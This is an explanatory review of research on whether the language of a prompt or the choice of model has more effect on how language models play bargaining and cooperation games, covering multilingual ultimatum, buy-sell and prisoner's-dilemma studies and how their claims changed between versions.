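# Does the language of a prompt change how language models play strategic games more than the choice of model does?

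## The games, the players and what "prompt language" can mean

Companies increasingly deploy large language models, which are programs that generate text, as agents that act on a user's behalf, for example by haggling over a price or sharing out a task with other systems. Researchers study how these agents treat one another using games from economics. A game is a set of rules that fixes what each player may do and what every outcome is worth. Most of these experiments have run in English, but a smaller group of researchers has repeated them in Punjabi, Vietnamese, Arabic and other languages with the same payoffs. Play differed between languages and between models, and published studies disagree about which difference is larger.

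Suppose two copies of one model bargain in English over how to divide 100 units, and the copy that proposes first gets 60. When they bargain in Punjabi under the same rules, the first proposer gets 55. When the game is in English again but a different model replaces the second copy, the first proposer gets 70. The language effect is the change in the outcome when only the language changes, which is 5 units in this invented example. The model effect is the change when only the model changes, which is 10 units, so the model matters more here.

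This comparison is easy to calculate but harder to design. Models choose their words partly at random, so each figure has to be an average over many games. In the example, the switch to Punjabi also affected both players, whereas the new model replaced only one. The ranking might also be different with Hindi or a third model.

### Games about dividing and trading

The division of 100 units is an ultimatum game. In its classical form, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the proposal is 70 for the proposer and 30 for the responder, accepting gives them those amounts and rejecting leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept even a single unit, and a proposer who knows this should offer no more. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) loosened these rules for language models by letting either player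 make counteroffers over as many as eight turns.

In the buy-sell game, the seller knows that an object cost 40 to make, the buyer is willing to pay 60 for it, and neither knows the other's figure. At an agreed price of 47, the seller advantage (the price minus the lowest price the seller would accept) is 7, and the buyer advantage is 13. The two always add up to 20. The rules allow a careless seller to agree to 30, which makes the seller advantage −10 and the buyer advantage 30.

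In the resource exchange game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other starts with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each player's goal is to maximise its total resources. They propose swaps until one accepts. In the games that Bianchi and colleagues ran, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, often offered 10 X for 3 Y. A player who makes that trade goes from 30 units to 23, while the other player goes from 30 to 37.

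Game theorists call a game distributive when the players divide a fixed amount, so that one's gain is the other's loss. The ultimatum game and the buy-sell game are distributive once the players have agreed to make a deal, though both lose if the negotiation fails. A game is integrative when some agreements are better for both players than other agreements. For example, if the first player in the exchange game valued each Y at two points and each X at one, and the second player did the reverse, each would start with 35 points. If they swapped all 25 X for all 25 Y, each would finish with 60.

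*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of negotiation in English and four Indian languages, classifies resource exchange as integrative. That label fits the second version of the game better than the first. The paper's payoff measure counts every unit of X and Y equally, so the two players' combined total is 60 both before and after any trade.

### Cooperation dilemmas

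In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) states the payoffs as penalties, so lower numbers are better. Each cell below gives a player's own penalty first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player defects | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

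Defecting gives a player a lower penalty whether the other player cooperates (0 instead of 2) or defects (6 instead of 10). Yet over ten rounds, two players who always defect each get a total penalty of 60, compared with 20 each if they always cooperate.

Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, since a partner can punish defection later. In theory, this reason disappears when both players know that the tenth round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both should defect then. Since defecting in round nine can't change what happens in round ten, both should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

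The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used three players, each of whom either keeps 10 units or puts them into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by a factor r and shares the result equally:

payoff = (r × total contributions) / 3 − own contribution

With r = 2, each player gains 10 if all three contribute. If one holds back, that player gains 13.33 and the other two gain 3.33 each. The experiments set r to 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. The temptation to hold back shrinks as r rises, because holding back earns a player an extra 6.33 when r is 1.1 but only 0.33 when r is 2.9.

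Repeated games also allow researchers to describe a player by a rule and not just by a cooperation rate. Four rules recur in this literature:

- Always cooperate: the player cooperates in every round, whatever the other does.
- Always defect: the player defects in every round, whatever the other does.
- Tit-for-Tat: the player cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other's previous move.
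- Win-Stay-Lose-Shift: the player repeats its last move if the other cooperated, and switches if the other defected.

The last two differ most clearly after a round in which both players defected. Tit-for-Tat prescribes another defection, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift a return to cooperation.

Ten moves are often too few to identify which rule a player is following. A player who cooperates ten times with a partner who also cooperates ten times fits three of the four rules equally well. In *More at Stake*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on 10,000 artificial games generated from the four rules, and ran it on the models' games. They used its output to compute strategy shares, the percentage of games in which a player's moves are classified as following a given strategy. These labels are approximate. In a later version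 of the paper, with newer models, about 95% of the Tit-for-Tat labels and 97% of the Win-Stay-Lose-Shift labels were assigned to play that matched none of the four rules exactly.

### Two test platforms

Most of the evidence comes from two open-source programs. Bianchi and colleagues built one of them, NegotiationArena, for free dialogue between two models. An English system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the exchange begins) sets out the rules, the player's resources and its goal. Each turn, the model fills in labelled fields, including its private reasoning, a message to the other player and a proposed trade. The software passes on the message and the trade but withholds the reasoning. Words therefore serve as both instructions and moves, because each player reads the other's messages.

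The system prompt ends with a slot for instructions about behaviour, and a line or two there can change outcomes a lot even when the language stays the same. By default, GPT-4 playing second almost never got more than half of the $100 in the ultimatum game. When Bianchi and colleagues told it to be cunning and to insult its opponent, it won 82% of the games that did not end in a tie. Its average payoff hardly rose, because more negotiations ended without a deal.

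FAIRGAME, a platform by Buscemi and colleagues, runs repeated matrix games like the prisoner's dilemma above. A configuration file sets the payoffs, the number of rounds and the model, and a separate text template for each language describes the game. In every round the software fills the template with the current payoffs and the history of play, sends it to each player and records a choice between "Option A" and "Option B". The players exchanged no messages in these experiments. Buscemi and colleagues wrote the templates in English, machine-translated them into French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, and had native speakers edit the results. They also assigned each player a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality, written in the language of the template.

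The platforms differ in how they pair models. A FAIRGAME configuration names one model to act as every player, so changing the model replaces all the players at once. Sinha and colleagues, who adapted NegotiationArena, used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and played each model against every other in both orders, but never against itself. All four are old by late 2026 standards. The later version of *More at Stake* uses newer models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, though several of these are their makers' small, cheap models.

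### Four things that studies call "language"

"The model played in Punjabi" can describe at least four different experiments.

"Prompt language" can mean the language in which the game's instructions are written, which is what FAIRGAME varies. For example, a model reads a Vietnamese description of the prisoner's dilemma and returns the name of an option, so its answer needs to contain very little Vietnamese.

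"Prompt language" can mean the interaction language, which the players must use with each other. To vary it, Sinha and colleagues kept the platform's English instructions and added the line "You speak and bargain only in [language]", followed by "Negotiate accordingly." Their English baseline had no such line, so the English and Punjabi conditions differ in whether the prompt includes this instruction as well as in the interaction language.

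"Prompt language" can refer to the reasoning language, in which a model writes its intermediate steps before it answers. A model can read English, reason in English and still send its messages in Hindi. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) separates the reading language from the reasoning language in a one-shot scenario where a model advises a nuclear-armed state on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. With the prompt in English throughout, an instruction to reason in Japanese cut the rate of launch recommendations from 93% to 37%. A study that translates the prompt and lets the reasoning language change with it would attribute the whole of such a change to the prompt. The result is not general, however, since five of the nine models tested recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

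Finally, "prompt language" can mean just the name of a language in the prompt. "Marwadi" is the name of both a form of speech and a community stereotyped in India as shrewd traders. When the word appears in an instruction, a model may act as a Marwadi trader, even if it continues to write in English. Sinha and colleagues attribute their Marwadi results in the buy-sell game to this stereotype, because they consider Marwadi too similar to Hindi for a linguistic explanation. Outside games, *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) draws the same distinction for advice on personal relationships. It compares four ways of prompting across languages with an English baseline, using 600 questions and 12 languages, and reports that their effects on features such as tentativeness and positive tone vary substantially by model.

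A single experiment can mix several of these. The added line in *The Language of Bargaining* both fixes the interaction language and names a language, so either could cause a shift in the outcome.

### What a strategic prior would be

A strategic prior is a model's tendency towards certain moves before it takes the payoffs and the opponent's play into account. A likely example comes from English-only experiments in which Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 play a buyer who valued an object at about ten times the seller's cost. Such a buyer should accept the seller's first price or try a lower one. GPT-4 instead offered more than the seller had just asked in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Bianchi and colleagues suspect a habit of meeting in the middle, which usually helps a negotiator but here only cost the buyer money.

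Language supplies a prior only if the habit changes with the language. This is conceivable because models learn from human writing, and people who write about bargaining in Punjabi may describe it differently from people who write about it in English. Switching to Punjabi could then change a model's opening offer, or make it more willing to refuse, before the opponent has made a move. Sinha and colleagues call this a "latent policy prior". They conjecture that English text over-represents consumers looking for a good deal, while commercial text in Indian languages reflects the bazaar. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

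An experiment can test this idea. A prior tied to Punjabi should show in first offers and persist when the instructions are rephrased. It should also push different models in roughly the same direction, at least where they have learned from similar text. If Punjabi makes one model a tougher bargainer and another a softer one, there is a language-by-model interaction, and it makes little sense to speak of a Punjabi way of playing. A gap between languages can also arise without such a prior, if the model follows Punjabi instructions less reliably or the translation has changed the game.

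There are three views on whether language or the choice of model matters more. Sinha and colleagues claimed in January 2026 that language does, but dropped the claim from their revised version. A second view is that the two matter about equally. Huynh and colleagues came close to this view in 2025, when they found that language was "at times" as strong an influence as the model. In the later version of *More at Stake*, they took the third view, concluding that the choice of model matters more.

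## The case that language outweighs the model

The boldest claim for language is in the first version of *The Language of Bargaining*, which Sinha and colleagues posted on 7 January 2026 while it was under review. They wrote in the abstract that "language choice can shift outcomes more strongly than changing models". In the introduction, they reported that in several settings, changing the language affected the division of the gains and the first player's advantage more than changing the model did.

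Because of the word "can", the claim is literally true if language makes a larger difference than the model in just one game with one set of models, even if the model matters more on average. Someone who reads only the abstract may well take it for a general ranking, which would need much more evidence.

### The January experiment

Sinha and colleagues ran the ultimatum, buy-sell and resource exchange games in English, Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati and Marwadi. The four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, always played in mixed pairs. In the Indian-language games, both players had the same instruction about which language to speak. The rules, the payoffs and the sampling settings (which control how randomly a model chooses words) stayed the same throughout. The researchers also told the models to give only a short summary of their reasoning.

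They report 3,600 games, from 4 models × 3 opponents × 2 orders of play × 5 languages × 10 runs × 3 games. This seems to count the order of play twice. Pairing each of the four models with three opponents already gives twelve ordered pairs, since GPT-4o against Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku against GPT-4o are separate entries. Twelve pairs, five languages, ten runs and three games come to 1,800.

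The results are consistent with the smaller number of games. In the English buy-sell games, the models reached a deal 97.44% of the time, which matches 114 deals in 117 games. The margins of error for the ultimatum game imply between 101 and 114 games per language. An average for one language in one game is therefore based on a little over 100 games, and a figure for one pair of models in one language is based on about ten.

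### How training text could move a price

The argument for a strategic prior is also the reason to expect prompt language to have a large effect. According to this argument, a model learns bargaining customs from the text of each language, so an instruction to bargain in Hindi makes it more likely to follow Hindi customs.

Sinha and colleagues name three kinds of custom that could carry over this way. The first is cultural values. The United States scores 91 and India 48 on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's individualism index, so the researchers expected English text to contain more competitive bargaining and Indian text more concern for the relationship. The second is manners, some of which are built into grammar. Hindi speakers have to choose between a formal and an informal "you" (*aap* or *tum*), and Sinha and colleagues describe Indian languages as leaving more to context than English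 does. The third is stereotypes, such as the image of Marwadis as shrewd traders.

This gives a reason to think that language matters, but it does not predict in which direction. Concern for the relationship should make a seller bargain less hard, while the habit of bazaar haggling, which they also expect to find in Indian text, should make the same seller bargain harder. One of the two could therefore explain a price change in either direction.

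The argument does not imply that language matters more than the model either, because models from different companies or of different sizes may also differ in what they have learned about bargaining. That part of the claim depends entirely on the results.

### What sellers earned

The main evidence comes from the buy-sell game, in which the seller's and the buyer's advantages add up to 20 units whenever they make a deal. The table gives the seller's average advantage in both versions of the study, and the seller's win rate in the January version. The win rate is the share of games, excluding draws, in which the seller did better than the buyer.

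| Language | Seller advantage, January | Seller win rate, January | Seller advantage, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.89 | 42% | 7.12 |
| Hindi | 7.49 | 32% | 8.22 |
| Gujarati | 8.44 | 37% | 7.93 |
| Punjabi | 11.14 | 50% | 8.17 |
| Marwadi | 12.32 | 60% | not included |

In the January games, an English-speaking seller took about a third of the 20 units, while a Marwadi-speaking seller took more than three fifths. The models reached a deal in at least 97% of games in every language, so the difference came almost entirely from the price.

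Chance is unlikely to explain the Marwadi gap of 5.43 units. Prices had a standard deviation of about 12 units in both languages, but each average covers more than 110 games. The gap is therefore roughly three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The gap between Punjabi and English, 4.25 units, is about two and a half times its standard error. Sinha and colleagues did not report significance tests in January, but both gaps would probably have passed them.

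Hindi and Gujarati fit their account less well. They wrote that the buyers' advantage in English becomes a sellers' advantage in Indian languages. That happened in Marwadi and Punjabi, but buyers kept the larger share in Hindi and Gujarati, and sellers won less often in those two languages than in English. Prices varied less in Hindi than in English, so perhaps fewer Hindi-speaking sellers agreed to ruinous prices, which would raise their average even though they won fewer games.

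All these figures measure only the language effect. Each average pools the twelve pairings of models, so the table doesn't show whether changing the model would make a difference of more or less than 5.43 units. But Sinha and colleagues mention that in English GPT-4o regularly sold at a large profit and GPT-3.5 Turbo often sold at a loss, which suggests that the model effect in this game is larger than 5.43 units.

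### How the six predictions fared

Sinha and colleagues derived six predictions from their ideas about culture and training text. A language effect could be real but unrelated to bargaining customs, and the predictions help test whether customs are the cause. If they are, the effects should go in the directions that the customs suggest.

Sinha and colleagues expected play in English to be assertive and to favour the first player, and play in Indian languages to be cooperative and balanced. In the ultimatum game, the proposer did win most often in English. But the models also reached agreement most often in English (98% of games) and least often in Hindi (88%), and Sinha and colleagues accepted that this partly contradicts their prediction. They called the prediction strongly supported in the buy-sell game because English favoured buyers, as they would expect of text from a consumer culture.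 But the seller is the first player in that game, so their prediction implied that English would favour sellers.

Sinha and colleagues predicted softer demands in Hindi, reasoning that Hindi speakers put things less directly. The average opening offer in the ultimatum game, the amount the proposer offers the other player, was 15.5 units out of 100 in Hindi and 21.7 in English. Proposers therefore asked to keep more in Hindi (about 84 units, compared with 78 in English). This is evidence against the prediction, though the researchers took the lower offer as partial support for it. They themselves describe the Hindi games as the most adversarial.

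The prediction for Marwadi was that the trader stereotype would improve results. The paper reports strong support for this in the ultimatum game, where the proposer earned 59.3 units in Marwadi and 58.4 in English. With this much variation between games, a gap of 0.9 could easily be chance. The buy-sell result is far more impressive, but both players were told to bargain in Marwadi, so if the word calls up a shrewd trader, it should make the buyer shrewd as well as the seller. The stereotype could still fit the seller's role better, because it is of a merchant. An experimenter could test this by giving the instruction to the buyer alone and seeing whether the price falls.

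Sinha and colleagues regard two more predictions as confirmed. The first is that language would have different effects in games about dividing value and games about creating it. The second is that simple games would reveal biases in training data more clearly than complex ones. They cite the size of the buy-sell effect as evidence for the second, but this is weak support because the three games differ in many ways besides their complexity.

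The remaining prediction was that weaker models would lose more performance outside English, while stronger models would keep their rank. The paper states no verdict on this prediction, although it is the only one of the six about how the effect of language depends on the model, and so bears most directly on the headline claim.

The January results are better evidence that something in the language condition changed play than that bargaining customs caused the change. Two of the predictions about direction at least partly failed, and the Marwadi prediction clearly held in only one game.

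### The revised version

The paper by Sinha and colleagues has since appeared, with a new abstract, in the 2026 listings of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The ICLR listing keeps the paper's title, and the abstract is identical in both listings. Neither listing names a track or a workshop. Both conferences generally exclude from their main programme work that has already appeared in another conference's proceedings, so at least one of the two is probably a workshop paper.

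In paraphrase, the two abstracts compare as follows.

| | January 2026 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English and four Indian languages | English and three Indian languages, without Marwadi |
| Language and model | A change of language can move outcomes more than a change of model | Language is correlated with outcomes, and the correlation holds across models |
| Who gains | Language reverses the proposer's advantage and redistributes the gains | No claim |
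| Type of game | Indian languages make play less stable when players divide a fixed amount, and lead to wider exploration when they can create value | The same, except that Indian languages are only associated with wider exploration |
| Tests in English only | Incomplete and possibly misleading | May not carry over to other languages |

Sinha and colleagues also ran each condition thirty times instead of ten, for a total of 4,320 games. That total comes from twelve ordered pairs, four languages, thirty runs and three games, so it counts the order of play only once. The experiment nominally grew by a fifth, but the number of games behind each average roughly tripled.

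In the larger experiment, the differences in seller advantage almost vanished, with averages ranging from 7.12 units in English to 8.22 in Hindi. This time Sinha and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the results together and checks whether some languages tend to rank higher than others. The p-value was 0.678, meaning that if language had no influence on the price, differences at least this large would still appear in about two thirds of such experiments.

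The missing Marwadi games explain only a small part of this. Without Marwadi, the January averages still span 4.25 units, from English to Punjabi, while in the revised version the gap between those two is 1.05 units. If the thirty runs include the original ten, the twenty new Punjabi runs must have averaged about 6.7 units, slightly below the new English ones. The January figure for Punjabi was therefore probably due at least partly to chance.

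A high p-value does not prove that language has no effect on prices. If results varied between games about as much as they did in January, the true Punjabi gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about −1 to 3 units. That range includes an effect of two units, which would be a tenth of what the players have to divide, but it excludes the January gap of 4.25.

Sinha and colleagues checked whether the players wrote in the required language and found that they did so between about 90% and 98% of the time, depending on the game and the language. Missing games are a greater concern. Twelve pairs with thirty runs each should give 360 buy-sell games per language, but the results cover 350 in English, 325 in Gujarati, 319 in Hindi and 308 in Punjabi. If the missing games came mostly from one model, the averages for different languages would reflect slightly different mixes of models, which could hide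 a language effect or create one.

Payoffs in the other games do not support the January claim any better. In the main runs of all three games, neither player's earnings in any Indian language differed significantly from those in English after Sinha and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The significant differences were in how the models bargained, such as how often they agreed in the ultimatum game and how much they traded in resource exchange. In the buy-sell game, Punjabi negotiations lasted about a third of a round longer than English ones.

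Sinha and colleagues do not explain in the revised abstract, conclusion or limitations why they withdrew the comparison with the model or why they dropped Marwadi. The new results are enough to justify withdrawing the comparison. They may have dropped Marwadi partly because their new language check could not reliably identify messages in it. They cite a language-identification resource that covers 22 Indian languages, and Marwadi is not one of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

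The retreat to "correlated" is too cautious in one respect. Sinha and colleagues chose the language of every game themselves, so a reliable difference between conditions is an effect of the conditions. The added instruction, rather than the language, may have caused that difference, but it is still more than a correlation. The weak point of the January version was its claim that language matters more than the model.

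The revised version keeps the practical conclusion that a test of negotiating models in English alone "should be considered incomplete", and that testing in several languages should be a requirement. Neither recommendation depends on language having a larger effect than the model. Language only has to change behaviour enough to make English results a poor guide to Hindi ones, and it can do that even if the choice of model matters several times as much.

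### What a defender can still claim

The January claim may hold for particular pairs of models. When GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed to GPT-4o in the ultimatum game, it earned 44 units in English and 26 in Gujarati, according to the first version of the paper by Sinha and colleagues. Stronger proposers earned about 56 in English. Switching to Gujarati thus lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's earnings by 18 units, more than the 12 or so that a stronger model would have added in English.

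The example illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it. Each average comes from about ten games. If the games of a single pair vary about as much as all the games together, the drop of 18 units is only about twice its standard error. The experiment also contains 144 such comparisons, since each of the twelve pairs played three different games in four languages other than English, so a few large gaps would appear by chance. An experimenter would need roughly 200 games in each of the three conditions to tell a language effect of 18 units from a model effect of 12, and would have to pick the pair before seeing any results.

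Averages over all pairs may also hide effects that cancel out. For example, GPT-4o earned less as a seller in Gujarati than in English, although the average over all the models was slightly higher in Gujarati. A company that uses only GPT-4o would care about that drop, not the average. But this argument weakens the case that there is a single Gujarati way of bargaining.

The claim is easiest to defend when the models are about equally good. Swapping one strong proposer for another changed little in English, so even a modest language effect would exceed the model effect. Someone choosing between two such models might do well to consider language first. The result would be different if GPT-3.5 Turbo were an option, since in the revised version GPT-4o beat it by nearly 20 units as an English-speaking seller.

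The Marwadi result is also unchanged since January, because Sinha and colleagues did not repeat those games. But the Punjabi gap looked almost as solid on the same number of games, and it shrank by three quarters when they tripled that number. Until someone reruns the Marwadi games with the label and the language separated, 5.43 units is best read as a rough upper estimate.

Finally, Sinha and colleagues concede that giving the instructions in English may have weakened the effect of language they wanted to measure. When they translated the whole prompt for the ultimatum game, the responder's earnings did differ significantly between languages, averaging 37 units in English and 27 in Punjabi.

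## The case that language and model matter about equally

Alessio Buscemi, The Anh Han, Trung-Kiet Huynh and colleagues have argued, based on games on the FAIRGAME platform, that language and the choice of model have effects of similar size. They made the claim most directly in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), the retitled second version of *More at Stake*. In the highlights above the abstract, they write that "linguistic framing rivals model architecture" in shaping strategic behaviour, where "architecture" means which model is playing.

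In FAIRGAME, changing the model affects every player, as changing the language does. In that respect it allows a fairer comparison than the bargaining games of Sinha and colleagues.

### Language differences in the first FAIRGAME games

In the first FAIRGAME experiments, the players cooperated more in some languages than in others even though they could not communicate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) describe this as a hidden channel through which bias can affect a group of agents.

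In December 2025, Huynh and colleagues ran their strategy classifier on prisoner's dilemmas that four models had played on the platform. Strategies clearly differed by model. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift made up 46.5% of the strategies identified for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often cooperated unconditionally (31.7%). GPT-4o had the lowest share of Always Defect, at 10.2%. Strategies also differed by language, with Arabic having the highest share of Always Defect, followed by Vietnamese. The researchers report that this pattern was consistent across the models.

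They called the effect "Linguistic-Cultural Priming", an idea close to the strategic prior that Sinha and colleagues proposed. If this idea is right, a language should push play in a similar direction across games. The group's later experiments can be used to check this.

### Letting the players exchange messages

Buscemi and colleagues tested whether the differences between languages would grow if the players could talk. They had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play games written in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. In half of the games, each player sent one message before every choice, and both players saw both messages. In these games, the language of the messages varied as well as the language of the prompt.

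The researchers ran 4,320 prisoner's dilemmas, some with one round and some with ten, and about a third as many games of the Battle of the Sexes. In the second game, the players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. If both pick A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 7. If both pick B, the rewards are reversed. If they pick different options, neither gets anything.

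The table describes what happened when the players could send messages, compared with games in which they could not.

| | English | Arabic | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, prisoner's dilemma | Lower penalties in most settings | Lower penalties | Higher penalties |
| GPT-4o, prisoner's dilemma | Slightly higher penalties | Slightly higher penalties | Slightly higher penalties |
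| Llama 4 Maverick, Battle of the Sexes | Often slightly lower rewards | Often slightly lower rewards | Equal or higher rewards |

In the prisoner's dilemma, switching Llama 4 Maverick from English to Vietnamese reversed the effect of messages, as did replacing it with GPT-4o in English. Either factor can therefore change a researcher's conclusion about communication, which is a reason to vary both. These reversals don't show that the two factors are equally strong, and Buscemi and colleagues did not compare the sizes of their effects.

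The effect of messages on Llama 4 Maverick's results also reversed between the two games. In Vietnamese, messages hurt the players in the prisoner's dilemma but either did no harm or helped in the Battle of the Sexes. In English and Arabic, the pattern was mostly the opposite. If Vietnamese made the model a more trusting or more suspicious partner, one would expect messages to help in both games or in neither. However, the Battle of the Sexes results have wide margins of error, so the reversal may be partly chance.

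Llama 4 Maverick had its lowest average penalties in Vietnamese, whether or not it could send messages. Its Vietnamese messages were also the longest. In ten-round dilemmas of unannounced length, they averaged 723 characters, compared with 651 in English and 562 in Arabic. Buscemi and colleagues think the differences in length have more to do with the languages than with strategy. For example, written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels.

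### A public good in English and Vietnamese

Huynh and colleagues ran their public goods game for ten rounds with three copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o. At the start, players contributed roughly 40% to 60% of the time in both languages. Contributions then fell, but in Vietnamese they often fell faster in the first rounds and ended lower.

The researchers suggest that English prompts may evoke norms of fairness and reciprocity more strongly, while Vietnamese prompts encourage players to protect their own payoff. On this account, when one player holds back early, the others interpret it more pessimistically in Vietnamese than in English.

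The strength of this pattern varied among the three models. With a cooperative personality, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a moderate gap, and Mistral Large contributed at almost the same rate in both languages. With a selfish personality, no model contributed more than about 2% of the time in either language, so language could hardly reduce cooperation further.

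The sample was also small. The plan was ten runs per condition, and the published curves are averages over ten runs for Mistral Large but only eight for Claude 3.5 Haiku and six for GPT-4o. Huynh and colleagues argue that a difference that persists after averaging is not a random fluctuation, but with so few runs it easily could be.

The same paper has stronger evidence that language can matter as much as the model. In its prisoner's dilemmas, models with lower penalties in English tended to have higher ones in Vietnamese. A company that ranked the models in English would have picked the wrong one for Vietnamese users. Mistral Large was among the models that defected heavily in Vietnamese even when both players had cooperative personalities, although language made no difference to its play in the public goods game.

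### The payoff-scaling study

The second version of the 2026 paper is the main source for the claim that language matters about as much as the model. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the FAIRGAME prisoner's dilemma by a factor λ of 0.1, 1 or 10, which changes the stakes but not the structure of the game. Two players who both cooperate each receive a penalty of 0.2, 2 or 20 per round.

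Each game had ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played against copies of themselves in English, French, Arabic, Mandarin Chinese and Vietnamese. Native speakers translated the templates, and the researchers translated them back into the original language to check that the meaning had survived. The cooperative and selfish personalities give four ordered pairings. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3 models × 5 languages × 3 values of λ × 4 pairings × 10 repetitions = 1,800 games.

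The researchers then labeled each player's ten moves with one of four strategies. They recorded every round as one of four outcomes: both players cooperated, both defected, the player exploited its partner, or the partner exploited the player. If the moves matched a strategy exactly, the player received that label. Otherwise, a classifier estimated how likely each strategy was. The classifier was a neural network that reads a sequence in order, so it could take earlier rounds into account. The researchers kept only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, which left 2,914 of the 3,600 sequences.

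About a quarter of these sequences matched more than one strategy, and Huynh and colleagues counted them once under each. Each strategy's percentage is therefore its share of the labels, not of the players.

| | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-for-Tat | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Mistral Large | 34 | 25 | 16 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 32 | 23 | 22 |
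| English | 28 | 22 | 23 | 27 |
| French | 28 | 24 | 19 | 29 |
| Vietnamese | 28 | 25 | 23 | 24 |
| Chinese | 32 | 28 | 18 | 22 |
| Arabic | 32 | 30 | 20 | 18 |

The share of Always Defect ranges from 19% to 32% between models and from 22% to 30% between languages, so the researchers could reasonably see the two as comparable influences. They read the table as showing two groups of languages. In Arabic and Chinese, about 60% of the labels were for unconditional strategies, which ignore what the other player does. In the other three languages, the labels were split almost evenly between unconditional and conditional strategies.

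They also wrote that statistical tests confirmed the effects of both stakes and language. But the tests they refer to cover only the stakes and how strongly different models respond to them. None of them measures whether the languages differ, or whether they differ as much as the models do.

The second version mainly found that higher stakes made the models more cooperative. The share of Always Defect fell from about 39% at λ = 0.1 to about 18% at λ = 10. Huynh and colleagues compared this with a mathematical model of evolution, in which a population of 100 players tends to copy whoever is doing better. The evolutionary model predicts that about 97% would always defect at λ = 10. It doesn't include language, so it can't explain why play differed between Arabic and English. The researchers attributed that difference to the cultural connotations of the prompt.

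The effect of language depended on the stakes. As the payoff scale λ rose, play changed most in French and least in Arabic. At λ = 10, English and French had almost the same strategy shares. Comparing the effects of language and model at a single payoff scale can therefore be misleading.

### Three small open-weight models

Huynh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B, three small open-weight models whose parameters anyone can download. They extended each game to thirty rounds and used six values of λ, from 0.01 to 1,000, for a total of 3,600 games.

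These games include the group's strongest evidence for the effect of language. Always Defect accounted for 34% of the labels in Arabic and 10% in Vietnamese, a wider gap than the one between Qwen3 (27%) and Gemma-3 (13%). By contrast, Tit-for-Tat's share varied more between models (36% to 57%) than between languages (40% to 45%). Whether language matters as much as the model therefore depends partly on the strategy.

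The paper describes these results in two ways that are difficult to reconcile. In the first, each language has its own level of cooperation, with the same ranking at all or most stakes, while in the second, each model has its own cooperative language. If the second is right, the ranking of languages in the pooled results depends on which three models the researchers chose.

### What changed in the latest version

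The latest version of the paper, which the journal *Interface Focus* has accepted, mostly reports a new experiment. Huynh and colleagues assembled its data in August and early September 2026.

| | Second version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, then three small open-weight models | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 |
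| Values of λ | Three, or six for the small models | Ten |
| Games | 1,800, then 3,600 | 10,000 |
| Play that fits several strategies | Counted under each of them | One label, chosen by the classifier |
| Higher stakes | More cooperation | Different responses from different models |
| Language | Rivals the choice of model | Small average effect that varies by model |

The statistics are also more careful. In the second version, the researchers treated the two players in a game as independent, although each reacts to the other's moves. Now they resample whole games to calculate margins of error. They also ran a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but moved it to the supplement because its maker offered it only as a preview, which others may not be able to test again.

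The finding about stakes did not generalize across models. Cooperation changed with the stakes (λ) in every model, but often in opposite directions. In English, Grok 4.20 went from cooperating 14% of the time at the lowest stakes to 100% at the highest, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 94% to 60%. Without Grok 4.20, the average effect of the stakes is no longer statistically significant.

The effect of language follows a similar pattern. The table shows each model's cooperation rate, in per cent, averaged over the ten payoff scales that Huynh and colleagues report.

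| | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 43 | 24 | 57 | 42 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 66 | 57 | 55 | 46 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71 | 73 | 76 | 71 | 84 | 75 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46 | 37 | 47 | 46 | 42 | 44 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 60 | 59 | 71 |
| All models | 62 | 60 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 61 or less in every language but English |

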